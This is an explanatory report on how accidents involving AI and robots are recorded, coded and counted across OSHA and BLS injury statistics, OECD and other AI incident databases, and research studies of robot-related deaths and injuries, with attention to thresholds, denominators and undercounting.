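# How Accidents Involving AI Are Counted, Classified and Reported: Workplace Injury Records, Product Safety Systems and AI Incident Databases

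## What accident reporting systems record, and what it means for AI to be involved

An accident reporting system collects reports of events that hurt people, damaged things or nearly did. Employers log injuries, airlines report collisions and hospitals report harm to patients. An agency or industry body gathers the reports, sorts them into categories and looks for patterns. Most of these systems are older than modern AI, but AI now steers cars and warehouse vehicles, reads medical scans and talks with people in distress, so some accidents involve it. An *AI-involved incident* is an event that caused or nearly caused harm and in which an AI system was present, operating or contributing, whether or not the AI was the cause.

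No single system collects all of these incidents. They are spread across workplace injury records, vehicle crash reports, consumer product complaints, emergency room data, recalls, medical device reports, AI incident databases, reports that new laws require from AI developers, and files from investigations and lawsuits.

### Four questions about any reporting system

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews reporting in nine US industries, including nuclear power and pesticides. It divides the design of a reporting system into seven dimensions, among them its policy goal, the level of risk it covers and the anonymity it offers. For someone who only wants to read the records, four questions are enough: who reports, what threshold applies, which facts the form codes, and who sees the result.

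In a European Commission poll that Wei and Heim cite, consumers with a product problem told the retailer or service provider 81% of the time, the manufacturer 26% of the time and a government agency only 10% of the time. A government database that depends on consumer reports therefore receives only a small share of the problems. One remedy is mandatory reporting, which Dixon and Frase (2024), in *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, define as reporting that regulations require of organizations, usually to a government agency. Under voluntary reporting, people and groups may report, often with guidelines to help them, but face no penalty if they don't. Citizen reporting, their term for accounts from the public, journalists and watchdog groups, supplies most of the material in the main AI incident databases.

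Mandatory systems mostly cover severe harm. Voluntary systems can also cover near misses (events that could have caused harm but did not), provided people trust them. The usual model is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. NASA runs it, so pilots do not report to their regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration. NASA removes names from the reports, and with some exceptions the regulator cannot use them for enforcement. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975. The Federal Railroad Administration copied the design and also had NASA run its system, which 23 of about 800 US railroads joined. A low count from a voluntary system may therefore mean that there were few accidents or that few people were willing to report them.

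The *reporting threshold* is the level of harm, or other condition, that requires someone to report an event. Small changes to it can exclude most of the reports a system would otherwise collect. In one hospital study that Wei and Heim cite, a rule limited to major harm would have kept fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents, and 82% of the incidents had caused no harm. The wording of a rule can also leave events unreported. Some US states exempted thefts of encrypted data from their breach notification laws, and companies then did not report such thefts even when the thief had also taken the encryption key. Some thresholds depend on a condition other than harm. An *automation trigger*, for example, makes an event reportable because an automated system was switched on, whether or not that system was at fault.

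The design of a reporting form also affects which facts can be counted. A coded fact has its own box or list of options, so an analyst can count it across thousands of reports in seconds. Everything else goes into the *narrative*, a short free-text account, where someone has to search for it and may not find it. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly wealthy countries, has designed a common form for AI incidents. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) lists 29 items, of which seven are mandatory: a title, a description, how the AI system relates to the incident, who is submitting the report, supporting material, severity and type of harm. The name of the AI system, the date and the country are optional. That makes the form easy for an outsider to complete, as intended, but a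 valid report could leave an analyst unable to tell which product was involved or whether a second report concerns the same event.

Who will read a report affects what people put in it. Regulators who can fine a company want to hold it accountable, while engineers need candid reports to prevent the next accident. Wei and Heim found that few systems achieve both accountability and candor. In a survey they cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to file incident reports if courts could not obtain them. Publishing reports lets outside researchers check them, but it may also make people less candid.

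The systems described so far carry out routine surveillance, collecting many brief reports in a uniform format. Investigating a single case is a different activity. RecallCheck's *Coca-Cola Refreshments* is a web copy of a 2015 report to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the US workplace safety regulator. Its one-sentence narrative is that an automated guided vehicle, meaning a driverless cart or forklift, struck an employee, who broke a leg and went to the hospital. By contrast, investigators from FACE, a US program that studies individual deaths on the job, examined a death involving a laser-guided vehicle. They advised employers to write the manufacturer's safety requirements into their own procedures and to train workers on the hazards specific to such machines. The OSHA report has too little detail to support such advice. But a single investigation, however good,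 cannot show how often driverless forklifts hurt people.

### Counts and rates

Frequency is a matter for surveillance, and here a count is easy to mistake for a rate. A count is the number of events on record. A rate divides the number of events by *exposure*, the amount of use during which harm could have occurred, such as miles driven, hours worked or conversations held. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, point out that a raw count of AI incidents mixes three quantities. Written as a product:

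recorded count = exposure × harms per unit of exposure × share of harms that someone reports

If the count of reported AI accidents doubles, the systems may have become twice as dangerous, people may have used them twice as much, or journalists may have begun to pay attention. Reporting involves several separate stages, and a report can go missing at any of them.

Their worked example concerns conversations in which US chatbot users seek support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm. They estimated about 4 million of these conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025. The number in which the chatbot encouraged self-harm, or failed to discourage it, rose from about 2.4 million to 4 million. That number grew by a factor of about 1.7 while total conversations tripled, so the rate fell from roughly 60 per 100 conversations to 33. Someone watching the AI Incident Database, a public collection built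 mainly from news reports, would have seen only that matching entries rose from 2 to 12.

These numbers are rough. Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to every chatbot, and OpenAI had measured the share of bad responses on conversations it described as challenging, so the totals in the millions may well be too high. The direction of change is more certain, but still not very certain. Their uncertainty model gave a 59% probability to "more exposure, less harm per use" and about 10% to both getting worse, with the remainder unclassifiable. The example does establish that the count of harms can rise, leaving people worse off in total, while the rate of harm per use falls.

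The count also depends on what is treated as one event. By the team's automated tally, those 12 database entries for 2025 represented between 10,014 and 110,025 separate harms, because a couple of them summarized problems across whole populations of users. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) lists whether to record a recurring failure as one incident or many among the field's unsettled questions.

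Denominators can also mislead. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference presentation on the OECD's news-based incident monitor, found that the number of reported incidents is rising while their share of all AI-related news events stays stable. The stable share is a reason for caution against concluding from the rising count that AI is going wrong more often. But the number of news events is a poor proxy for how much AI is used, so the rate of harm per use could be rising or falling while the share stays stable.

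### Four degrees of involvement

Anyone counting AI-involved incidents first has to decide how closely the AI must be connected to the harm. There are four degrees of connection, and all of them can occur in one warehouse. Suppose the warehouse has a mobile robot that carries shelves and uses a learned vision model to detect people.

- **The AI was present.** The robot stands switched off in its charging bay. A worker trips over a loose strap beside it and breaks a wrist.
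- **It was operating.** The robot is driving its usual route at the far end of the aisle when a badly stacked box falls on the worker.
- **Its behavior contributed.** The worker steps out from behind a rack, a meter ahead of the robot. The model is slow to recognize a person and the robot brakes late. Prompt braking would not have prevented the collision or the broken ankle, but the late braking makes the fracture worse.
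- **Without that behavior the harm would not have happened.** The worker stands in plain view on a marked walkway. The model classifies the spot as empty floor and the robot drives into the worker, although it had ample room to stop.

A floor plan is enough to establish presence, and a switch position or log entry is enough to establish operation. The other two require *attribution*, which means naming something in the record, such as an AI component, as a cause or contributor. The fourth also requires someone to judge what would have happened otherwise. Even then, the AI need not be the only cause or the party to blame. For example, a barrier along the walkway might also have prevented the injury.

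"Otherwise" can be ambiguous. If a car's automatic brake fails to react to a pedestrian, a working brake would have prevented the collision, so by that comparison the failure belongs in the fourth degree. But a car with no automatic brake would also have hit the pedestrian. The OECD's form is consistent with the first comparison, because it lists "failure to act", where a system misses something it was expected to handle, as a direct link between AI and incident, along with "direct cause" and "contributing factor". Its indirect links are overreliance or misuse, human error, and failure to comply with the law. A submitter may tick several. Apart from "other", the form has no box for an AI system that was merely present or running.

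Older records often show that a technology was present and little else. OSHA's *Accident Search Results* for the keyword "Robot" include an April 2023 entry titled "Employee Dies Of Natural Causes". Anyone who counted keyword matches as robot accidents would include this death.

### The OECD's definitions of incident and hazard

Perset and Aranda (2024), in *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms*, set out the definitions that much later work has adopted. An *AI incident* is an event, a circumstance or a series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of at least one AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" any of four harms:

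- injury or other harm to the health of people, including their mental health;
- disruption of critical infrastructure;
- violations of human rights, or breaches of laws that protect fundamental, labor or intellectual property rights;
- harm to property, communities or the environment.

The OECD defines an *AI hazard* the same way, except that the AI system "could plausibly lead to" such an incident. Near misses therefore count as hazards. If the robot on the walkway had stopped just short of the worker, the OECD would class the event as a hazard, while the AI Incident Database, whose definition includes a "near harm event", could list it as an incident.

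Definitions also differ on how closely the AI must be linked to the harm. Dixon and Frase describe an AI incident as harm that can be linked directly to the behavior of an AI system, which covers the late braking and the misread walkway. The OECD also includes harm that an AI system causes indirectly, such as when a doctor accepts a wrong suggestion from a diagnostic tool. Neither definition covers the falling box, but the broader term "AI-involved incident" does, because the robot was operating. These differences in definition alone can lead two analysts to different totals from the same reports.

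### Automation, robots and learned models

These definitions all assume that the reader of a record can tell an AI system from another machine. Ordinary automation carries out steps that an engineer specified, such as starting a conveyor when a sensor trips. A fixed-program robot is automation with an arm or wheels, and it repeats programmed movements. A learned model gets its behavior from training on data, so no engineer wrote the rule it uses to tell a person from a pallet. The categories overlap because "robot" refers to the body and "learned model" to the source of the behavior, so a robot may run on a fixed program, a learned model or a mixture.

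The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an AI system as one that "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. This definition includes a vision model but not a welding arm that repeats a fixed cycle. Brief accident records seldom include the information about the software needed to apply it.

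Sometimes an accident report contains enough detail for a good guess about whether AI was involved. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Killed When Struck By A Robotic Arm* reproduces OSHA's summary of a death in March 2018. A 63-year-old worker adjusted a sensor in a robotic cell, asked the operator to restart it, watched three robots complete two cycles, and stepped in during the third cycle. One robot came down on the worker's head. The robot seems to have been repeating a fixed program.

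A 2019 case is harder to classify. The Machine Record's *Employee Dislocates And Fractures Hip When Pinned By AGV* reproduces an OSHA summary in which someone changed an automated guided vehicle's software so that it treated a previously excluded area as free. The vehicle set down a pallet of tile there and pinned a worker who was labeling pallets. A coworker pressed an emergency stop, but it failed. Without the software change, the vehicle would have stayed out of the area. But a person made that change, and nothing in the summary suggests that the vehicle used a learned model. An analyst who searched for "software" would find the case and might well classify it as an AI accident.

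More often the text has too little detail for even a guess. In June 2021 a worker in Grandview, Missouri, was working on a stalled automated guided vehicle when a second one struck and broke the worker's leg. RecallCheck's *Silgan Dispensing Grandview* reproduces the injury report to OSHA, which coded the source of injury as handling machinery. The machine in the 2015 Coca-Cola case was also described as an "automated guided vehicle" but was coded under powered industrial vehicles. The Machine Record's *Employee Is Struck By AGV And Sustains Broken Leg* reproduces another OSHA summary, apparently of the same Missouri accident, which adds that the vehicle's forks caused the injury. Neither text explains how the second vehicle steered or whether it could detect a person. It may have followed tape on the floor with no way to detect anyone, or it may have used a learned model that failed to recognize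 the worker.

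## Official workplace injury statistics and their missing field for AI

Nobody who filled in a form about the Grandview accident had to explain how the vehicle steered. The standard US injury report has four questions about the accident: what the worker was doing beforehand, what happened, what the injury was, and which object or substance directly harmed the worker. The employer first has to decide whether the injury should be recorded, and government coders later turn answers to such questions into national statistics.

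### The employer's log

*Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*, a handbook page from the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which compiles the national figures, sets out OSHA's test for which cases employers must log. They must log a work-related case that involves loss of consciousness, days away from work, restricted duties or a job transfer, or medical treatment beyond first aid. Some diagnoses, including broken bones, punctured eardrums and cancer, must be logged even if none of these apply. Near misses are not logged. For example, if a warehouse robot bumps a worker who then needs stitches, the employer must log the case even if the worker is back the next morning, but not if the worker only needs a bandage and carries on working.

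The log, Form 300, has one line per case. Form 301, the incident report, holds the narrative, and Form 300A holds the yearly totals. These forms used to stay mostly at the workplace. Starting with the 2016 records, OSHA has required employers with 250 or more workers, and those with 20 to 249 in certain industries, to submit the totals electronically. Since 2023, some employers must also send details from the log and the incident reports, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Supporting Statement for Survey of Occupational Injuries and Illnesses*.

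Occupational Health & Safety's *Inspector General Flags OSHA Data Gaps and Mine Emergency Readiness* (2026) describes an audit by the Labor Department's inspector general, which found that an average of 59% of establishments failed to submit the yearly injury reports that OSHA requires between 2016 and 2020. OSHA could not tell which establishments had to report, so it could not remind the right employers or effectively cite those that broke the rule. An employer may keep an accurate log and never send it, so the 59% is not an estimate of missing injuries. But a count of robot accidents in OSHA's electronic records covers an incomplete and probably unrepresentative set of employers.

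### The 24-hour report

Employers must also report the most severe cases directly to OSHA, within eight hours for a death and within 24 hours for an inpatient hospitalization, an amputation or the loss of an eye. OSHA's *Summary of Severe Injury Reports* counts 19,690 hospitalizations and amputations for 2022 and 2023, about 27 reports a day. OSHA removes names from the reports and publishes them with their narratives. It keeps deaths in a separate database.

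These reports are easy to search, but they cover only about half of US workers, because many states run their own safety programs and the public file omits most of their cases. OSHA also removes incidents on public highways, which fall outside its reporting rule. An injury to an automated truck's safety operator could therefore appear in the file if the truck caused it in a depot, but not if it happened on an interstate. OSHA warns against treating the data as representative of US workers, citing underreporting by employers among other reasons.

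### The survey and the census

The Bureau of Labor Statistics produces national figures on nonfatal injuries by surveying about 225,000 workplaces a year. Private employers must respond by law. Employers copy their answers from their injury logs, and the bureau notifies sampled employers who are normally exempt from keeping logs that they must do so for that year. OSHA never sees the responses, which removes one motive for omitting cases from the survey. But OSHA inspectors can ask to see the logs, so employers still have that motive to leave cases off them, and the survey misses those cases.

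The November 2026 edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses* puts the 2025 total for private industry at 2.4 million cases, down 3.0% from 2024 and the lowest in a series that goes back to 2003. About half of that drop came from respiratory illnesses, which had soared during the pandemic. The survey also produces a rate:

cases per 100 full-time workers = (number of cases ÷ total hours worked) × 200,000

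The 200,000 is the number of hours 100 full-time people work in a year. A warehouse with 12 cases and 500,000 hours of work would have a rate of 4.8, a little above the 2025 rate of 4.4 for injuries in warehousing and storage.

The survey's injury rates have a strength that most collections of AI incidents lack, which is a denominator. But that denominator includes hours of work of every kind. The warehousing injury rate was 4.6 in 2024. Robots may have taken over some dangerous lifting since then, or they may have caused new injuries that improvements elsewhere outweighed. To tell which happened, we would need the hours people worked near robots or under software that set their pace, and the survey does not collect them.

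The survey also asks employers to describe an accident only if the worker missed at least a day or spent at least a day on restricted or different duties, and each employer submits at most eight such cases. In 2025, roughly 1.0 million of the 2.4 million cases, or 42%, involved neither. A worker who got stitches after being bumped by a robot and returned to regular duties the next morning is counted in the national total, but the survey doesn't record that a robot was involved.

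The Bureau of Labor Statistics counts deaths in a separate Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries, which does not depend on the employer's log. Its *Census of Fatal Occupational Injuries Summary, 2024* (2026) reports 5,070 deaths, or 3.3 per 100,000 full-time workers. Staff confirm each death from several documents, such as death certificates, compensation reports and news stories, and reviewed more than 25,500 documents for 2024. The census includes self-employed people, whom the survey leaves out. A self-employed courier knocked down by a delivery robot would therefore appear in federal statistics only if the fall was fatal.

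### Coding an accident

The survey and the census both describe accidents with the Occupational Injury and Illness Classification System (OIICS), which consists of five classifications. The bureau's handbook gives the example of a factory worker who loses a finger when her clothing catches in an industrial stamping machine. The codes below appear to come from version 2.01 of the system.

| Classification | What it describes | Code for this case |
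|---|---|---|
| Nature | The physical injury or illness | 1311, amputation |
| Part of body | Where the injury is | 4420, finger(s) |
| Event or exposure | How the injury came about | 6410, caught in running equipment or machinery |
| Primary source | The object, substance, exposure or motion that inflicted it | 3560, presses, except printing |
| Secondary source | An object, substance or person that contributed | 9110, clothing |

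Now suppose the press has a camera and a learned model that should stop it when a hand or sleeve comes too close, and the model misses the sleeve. Every code stays the same, so the record would be indistinguishable from that of an accident on a decades-old press with a foot pedal. The model does not fit the secondary source field, where a contributing cause would most naturally go, because the bureau defines a secondary source as an object, substance or person, and the clothing already occupies the only such field. The codes show that a press was there and running, but they have no place for what controlled it.

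Software that directs people leaves even less trace in injury records. *Deep neural networks for worker injury autocoding* (Alexander Measure, 2017), a paper from the bureau, gives a typical survey narrative in which a nurse strains her lower back catching a patient who slips. The event code is overexertion in catching, and the source code is the patient. If a scheduling program had left the ward one nurse short, the codes would be the same, and the narrative would probably not mention the program.

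Even when an injury category names a machine that AI might drive, it can be too broad to show whether AI was involved. The National Safety Council, a US safety organization, notes that "forklift" in these data describes the source of an injury, not the event. Forklifts were the source of 84 deaths in 2024 and of 25,110 injuries with lost or restricted days in 2023 and 2024. The council's description of the category includes prongs that lift materials but does not mention a driver, so it would seem to cover driverless forklifts too. Researchers who want to separate driverless forklifts from driven ones have to read the injury narratives, as researchers did for the robot injury studies in the next section.

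### Version 3 and the break in the series

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Request for Comment*, published in 2020 with a complete draft of version 3.0, said the revision added codes for technologies that were not in wide use when the bureau wrote the previous version, such as drones and self-driving vehicles. The bureau has used the revised system since the 2023 data. Some AI-involved incidents are now easier to find because coders can separate self-driving vehicles from other vehicles. But a code for the type of vehicle shows only that the vehicle was present, which is the weakest of the four degrees of involvement. The draft also introduced codes for the worker's activity and location, which might help show who was doing what around a machine, but the bureau planned to use them only for deaths.

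The revision also interrupted every series that depends on the codes. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupational Safety and Health Changes to OIICS, NAICS and SOC* lists breaks in 2011 and 2023 for both the survey and the census. If the count for a category of industrial vehicle fell by 10% between 2022 and 2023, the published table would not show whether there were fewer accidents or coders had moved some of the vehicles to a new category. Total injury counts are unaffected because they do not use the codes.

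The new categories cannot yet show a trend because only one set of figures has been published. Since 2021 the bureau has combined two years of data when reporting the circumstances of nonfatal injuries. The first figures in version 3, for 2023 and 2024 together, came out in January 2026 in an earlier edition of *Employer-Reported Workplace Injuries and Illnesses*, and the next set is due in 2027. OSHA still used version 2.01 in its summary of severe injuries for 2023, so the two agencies coded accidents from the same year under different versions.

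### Machines that assign the codes

The survey gathers some 280,000 case descriptions a year, which the bureau codes using both people and software. It began using software to assign some occupation codes with the 2014 data, and later extended this to the injury codes. The software described by Measure was trained on about 1.3 million already coded cases. For each new narrative, it calculates a probability for every possible code and picks the most likely one. If that probability falls below a set threshold, the case can go to a person instead.

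Software was assigning 98% of the codes for the nature of the injury and 96% of those for the body part by 2018, according to estimates in bureau slides. It assigned a smaller share of the codes for event and source, between 60% and 78%, and these two matter most for finding out how a machine hurt someone. By 2024 the bureau had moved to a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's chatbots, and had extended the software to secondary sources. Staff still have instructions to review the automatic codes.

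This probably improved the data. To test a neural network against the existing process, Measure had three experts in different regions independently recode each of 1,000 cases, and national staff settled the disagreements. Judged by those answers, the network made 39% fewer errors than the bureau's human coding process and 24% fewer than its earlier software. The human baseline was not high, as pairs of expert coders agreed only 70.4% of the time in one exercise.

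The network was less accurate on rare codes. Its accuracy on body part, its best classification, was 91.9%, but on a score that gives every code equal weight, the best result for any classification was 73.4 out of 100. Human coders also did worse on rare codes. A code for self-driving vehicles is both rare and new, so the software would have had few past cases to learn from. Measure warned in 2017 that a change of classification system might force the bureau to return to manual coding until it had enough new examples.

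### How many injuries never reach the survey

An injury gets into the survey only if the worker mentions it, the employer judges it work-related and logs it, and someone copies the log correctly. Researchers estimate the number of missed injuries by matching survey records with a second list, usually claims for workers' compensation, the insurance that pays injured employees' medical bills and part of their lost wages. The best-known attempt, *How Much Work-Related Injury and Illness Is Missed by the Current National Surveillance System?* (Rosenman and colleagues, 2006), matched Michigan survey records from 1999 to 2001 with compensation claims and other state records. It found that the national system had missed 61% of the cases, or up to 68% after adding an estimate of the cases that were on none of the lists.

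That extra estimate comes from capture-recapture, a method that biologists developed for counting animals. Call the number of injuries on one list *n*₁, the number on the other *n*₂, and the number on both *m*. The total is then

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

Suppose the survey contains 600 injuries, the compensation files contain 500, and 400 appear in both. The survey then captured 80% of the compensation cases. If it also captured 80% of all injuries, the total is 600 / 0.8 = 750. The two sources together contain 700 different injuries, so an estimated 50 are in neither.

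The method assumes that the lists are independent, meaning that an injury's presence on one does not change its chance of being on the other. This is doubtful in workplaces, because an employer who discourages reporting may keep an injury off both lists. If such employers had another 250 injuries that appeared on neither list, the true total would be 1,000, but the formula would still give 750. The estimate can just as easily be too high. If misspelled names hide 50 of the 400 matches, *m* falls to 350 and the estimate rises to about 857.

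The two lists also count slightly different things. According to the bureau, many states' compensation programs leave out kinds of cases that belong on the OSHA log, and coverage and reporting differ from state to state. A case that appears in only one list may have been wrongly omitted from the other, or it may never have belonged there. The Michigan percentages are therefore good evidence that the undercount was large there around 2000, but weak evidence of its exact size anywhere today.

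Asking workers directly would avoid relying on employers' reports, and the bureau tried this in a telephone pilot in 2018. After the pilot, it stopped trying to replicate the employer survey and aimed to complement it, probably with an online questionnaire, according to Yu and Van Horn (2020) in *Developing self-administered questions to collect occupational injury and illness classification (OIICS) data*. As of September 2020, there was no launch date.

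Coding was one obstacle, because untrained people could not be expected to find their way through hundreds of codes. Yu and Van Horn therefore planned to test shorter lists in plain language. Volunteers would describe their own injuries, sort examples into categories and look for the right category for made-up accidents. Yu and Van Horn acknowledged that a fixed list might not cover what had happened to people. That risk seems greatest for unusual causes, and a worker may not know what software was running the machine.

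No one can apply these undercount figures to AI-involved injuries with confidence. Capture-recapture requires identifying those injuries in both the survey and the compensation files, and neither source marks them. They may be undercounted at the average rate, or at a different rate if they are concentrated among employers who report unusually well or badly.

### Britain and the European Union

Britain's national regulator, the Health and Safety Executive, compares employers' injury reports with workers' answers in a large household survey, a check the US has only piloted. The Reporting of Injuries, Diseases and Dangerous Occurrences Regulations (RIDDOR) require employers to report deaths, certain serious injuries such as amputations and most fractures, and injuries that keep someone from their normal work for more than seven days. The regulator estimates that employers report only about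 half of the nonfatal injuries they should.

The British threshold is higher than the US log's, and the worker with stitches would not meet it. But RIDDOR also covers listed "dangerous occurrences", such as the collapse of lifting equipment, even if nobody is hurt. A crane that dropped its load beside a worker could therefore be reportable, but a driverless forklift that braked just in time would normally not be.

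Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, counts accidents that cause more than three days' absence from work, and deaths within a year of the accident. Its coding can cover an earlier stage of the accident than the American system does, because countries can record the "deviation", meaning what went wrong, separately from the contact that caused the injury. One kind of deviation, loss of control of a machine or vehicle, is useful for studying automation, although it does not distinguish between a distracted driver, a worn brake and a faulty vision model.

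Comparing accident rates between EU countries is risky because some countries collect reports through insurance systems that give people a financial reason to report, while others rely on employers' legal duty to report. Romania, for instance, has reported one of the EU's lowest nonfatal accident rates and one of its highest fatal ones. Since deaths are harder to hide, underreporting is a likelier explanation than unusually safe workplaces.

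### Changes in 2025 and 2026

None of the recent changes to US data collection adds a field for software. In July 2025 OSHA withdrew a plan to give musculoskeletal disorders, such as strains from repeated lifting, their own column on the log, according to Mondaq's *OSHA Issues NPRMs Affecting 26 Standards, Proposes Key Changes for Employers* (2025). Employers must still log these injuries, but the column would have made them easier to count at each workplace. Harm from a faster pace of work would probably show up as injuries of this kind.

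President Trump fired the bureau's commissioner in August 2025, and the American Statistical Association found that about a third of the bureau's leadership posts were vacant. That autumn's government shutdown delayed the 2024 injury data from November to January, according to *Fatal and Nonfatal Injuries at Longtime Low, 2026 BLS Report Reveals* (Mehta, 2026). The bureau also says it dropped 2,669 workplaces from the 2025 survey, all in states that do not help run it, although the private and public subtotals it gives add up to 3,524. Either number is under 2% of the sample, so national totals should barely change, but estimates for rare kinds of accident rely on less data and could be affected more.

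The bureau returned to its November schedule for publishing injury totals in 2026. As of that release, it had set no date for publishing data on 2025 deaths, and it will not publish the circumstances of 2025 nonfatal injuries until 2027.

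## Studies that search injury records for robots and work-pacing software

Before 2023, the codes used to classify US injury data had no category for robots. A surgical robot, for example, had the same code for source of injury as X-ray machines and other medical equipment. To count robot accidents in this data, researchers search the injury narratives for words such as "robot" and read the matching records.

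### How a keyword search works

The National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health (NIOSH), the federal agency that studies workplace injuries, has produced much of this research. *Robot-related fatalities at work in the United States, 1992–2017* (Layne, 2023), by a member of its staff, searched the Bureau of Labor Statistics' census of workplace deaths. The search terms included "robot", "cobot" (a robot designed to work alongside people), "autonomous", "driverless" and "exoskeleton". "Lifting arm" counted only if the written account of the death also mentioned a machine that these arms often serve, such as a stamp press. Brand names could not be used as search terms because the bureau removes them from the accounts.

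Layne then read every hit to check that a robot had been involved. Some narratives mentioned a robot only because the person who died normally worked with one, though the robot played no part in the accident. A fall from a height during work on a robot would count even if the robot never moved, so the confirmed cases range from deaths where a robot was merely present to deaths where a robot crushed someone.

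Researchers can remove false hits by reading the narratives, though this takes time. Missed cases are a bigger problem, because nobody reads the narratives that contain none of the search terms. Of the deaths Layne confirmed, 88% had "robot" in the narrative, so finding a case depended largely on whether the writer had used that word. Layne thought the search may have undercounted deaths and suggested that "manipulator" and "effector" might have found more.

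### Why NIOSH has published both 41 and 61 deaths

Layne confirmed 41 robot-related deaths in 26 years, or 1.6 a year. Stationary robots accounted for 34 of them. In 32 cases the robot hit or crushed the worker while moving under its own power, and in 24 someone was doing maintenance on it.

When NIOSH (2017) announced its new Center for Occupational Robotics Research, it said its researchers had identified 61 robot-related deaths between 1992 and 2015. Layne's study covers those years and two more but includes 20 fewer deaths, so at least 20 of the original 61 must be missing from it.

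The extra years could only have raised the total, so the two searches must have accepted different cases. The announcement doesn't explain how the researchers found the 61, and Layne's paper doesn't mention them. Most likely, the earlier search used a looser definition or included hits that nobody had checked closely. Losing a third of the cases on review would not be unusual, since reviewers in the Ohio study described below rejected more than half of their hits. But this is an inference, and NIOSH may have had another reason.

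NIOSH now uses the lower number, 41 deaths, in its online overview, *Robotics in the Workplace*, and in *NIOSH Robotics Research in Other Industries*, a set of slides by the center's coordinator (Carr 2023). This is the better figure to quote because Layne published the method, although the true number is probably higher. Carr's slide presents the 41 deaths under the heading "Traditional robots have a good safety record". That may well be right, but the count cannot establish it without data on workers' exposure to robots.

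Among the 41 deaths, the narratives mentioned maintenance in 42% of those from 1992 to 2004 and 73% of those from 2005 to 2017. Maintenance may have accounted for a larger share of deaths in the later period, but the narratives also became more informative. They included the type of robot in 53% of the earlier cases and 91% of the later ones, and the bureau greatly expanded the space for text from 2011. Some of the earlier deaths may have happened during maintenance that nobody recorded.

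### Severe injuries and compensation claims

*Robot-related injuries in the workplace* (Sanders, Sener and Chen, 2024) identifies 77 nonfatal robot-related accidents from 2015 to 2022 in the severe injury reports that employers send to OSHA. Stationary robots were involved in 54 of them, which caused 66 injuries, mainly finger amputations and fractures to the head and torso. Mobile robots were involved in the other 23, which mostly caused leg and foot fractures. Mobile robots were therefore involved in 30% of these accidents but only 17% of the deaths Layne counted, many of which date from years when such machines were rare.

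The largest US collection by far comes from workers' compensation. In *Robot-Related Workers' Compensation Claims in Ohio, 2001–2020*, Suresh, Konda and colleagues (2026) searched claims to Ohio's state-run insurer, each with a narrative of one to three sentences. Their search terms were much broader than Layne's and included "manipulator", "machine vision" and "teach pendant" (a handheld robot controller), along with misspellings such as "robto" and "autonomuos".

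The search returned 2,399 claims. Three reviewers read each one and rated it from 1 (definitely robot-related) to 5 (definitely not). A claim went straight into the study if all three gave it a 1 or 2, and the reviewers discussed uncertain cases until they agreed. They kept 1,076 claims, or 45% of those the search returned.

Most of these injuries were minor. Ohio classified 917 claims, or 85%, as medical-only, meaning the worker missed no more than seven days of work. The other 159 were lost-time claims, with at least eight days off work. Cuts and bruises were the most common diagnoses. Medical-only claims made up 9% of the $8.3 million total cost, while six cases of permanent total disability accounted for about half of it.

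The term "robot-related" also covers more than being hit by a robot. Contact with objects or equipment caused 58% of the injuries, overexertion (such as lifting robot parts) caused 21%, and falls, slips and trips caused 11%. In construction, five falls accounted for 99% of the $1.29 million in costs.

Robot claims fell by 51% over the 20 years, and Suresh and colleagues suggest that new robot safety standards may have helped. The study offers only weak evidence for this. They could not calculate claim rates because they lacked reliable employee counts for all employers, and they did not compare robot claims with other Ohio claims. Factories may have employed fewer people or become safer for reasons unrelated to robots.

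They also express concern about a rise in service sector claims, from six in 2001 to eight in 2020, but it was not statistically significant. Of the sector's 158 claims over the whole period, 98 came from temporary workers placed in manufacturing. The industry code described the staffing agency that employed them, so the sector totals alone don't show that these were factory accidents.

### A Korean series with inconsistent dates

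In *Critical Hazard Factors in the Risk Assessments of Industrial Robots*, Lee, Shin and Lim (2021) collected 369 robot accidents in South Korea from government statistics and investigation reports for 2009 to 2019. They call this period a decade, but their average of 34 accidents a year fits eleven years, counting both 2009 and 2019.

Other figures in the paper are inconsistent. It reports between 27 and 49 accidents a year, with the lowest number in 2007, two years before its data series starts. It also cites an earlier investigation of 273 robot accidents from 2011 to 2015, or about 55 a year, which is above its own maximum. If both sets of numbers described the same accidents, the remaining six years would contain only 96, or 16 a year, well below the paper's minimum of 27.

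The earlier investigation presumably used a different definition or source. The total of 369 roughly indicates the scale, but the series is too uncertain to show whether Korean robot accidents rose or fell.

### Why Ohio has more cases than the federal reports

| Study | Records | Period | Robot cases | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layne | US census of workplace deaths | 1992–2017 | 41 | 1.6 |
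| Sanders and colleagues | Severe injury reports to federal OSHA | 2015–2022 | 77 | 9.6 |
| Suresh and colleagues | Ohio compensation claims | 2001–2020 | 1,076 | 53.8 |
| Suresh and colleagues | Ohio lost-time claims only | 2001–2020 | 159 | 8.0 |
| Lee and colleagues | South Korean statistics and investigations | 2009–2019 | 369 | 33.5 |

Ohio's workers' compensation insurer recorded more than five times as many robot injuries a year as OSHA received from all the places under its direct authority, including Ohio. Most of the difference comes from OSHA's higher reporting threshold. A worker who needs a few stitches can file a compensation claim, but the employer does not have to send OSHA a severe injury report.

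If only lost-time claims are counted, Ohio's figure falls to eight a year, close to the federal ten, but the two groups contain different injuries. A broken arm that is treated in the emergency room without a hospital admission and keeps a worker home for three weeks leads to a lost-time claim but no severe injury report. Losing a fingertip leads to a severe injury report, but if the worker returns after five days, the claim is medical-only. Finger amputations were among the main injuries that Sanders and colleagues found, whereas fewer than five of the 1,076 Ohio claims had a diagnosis of amputation.

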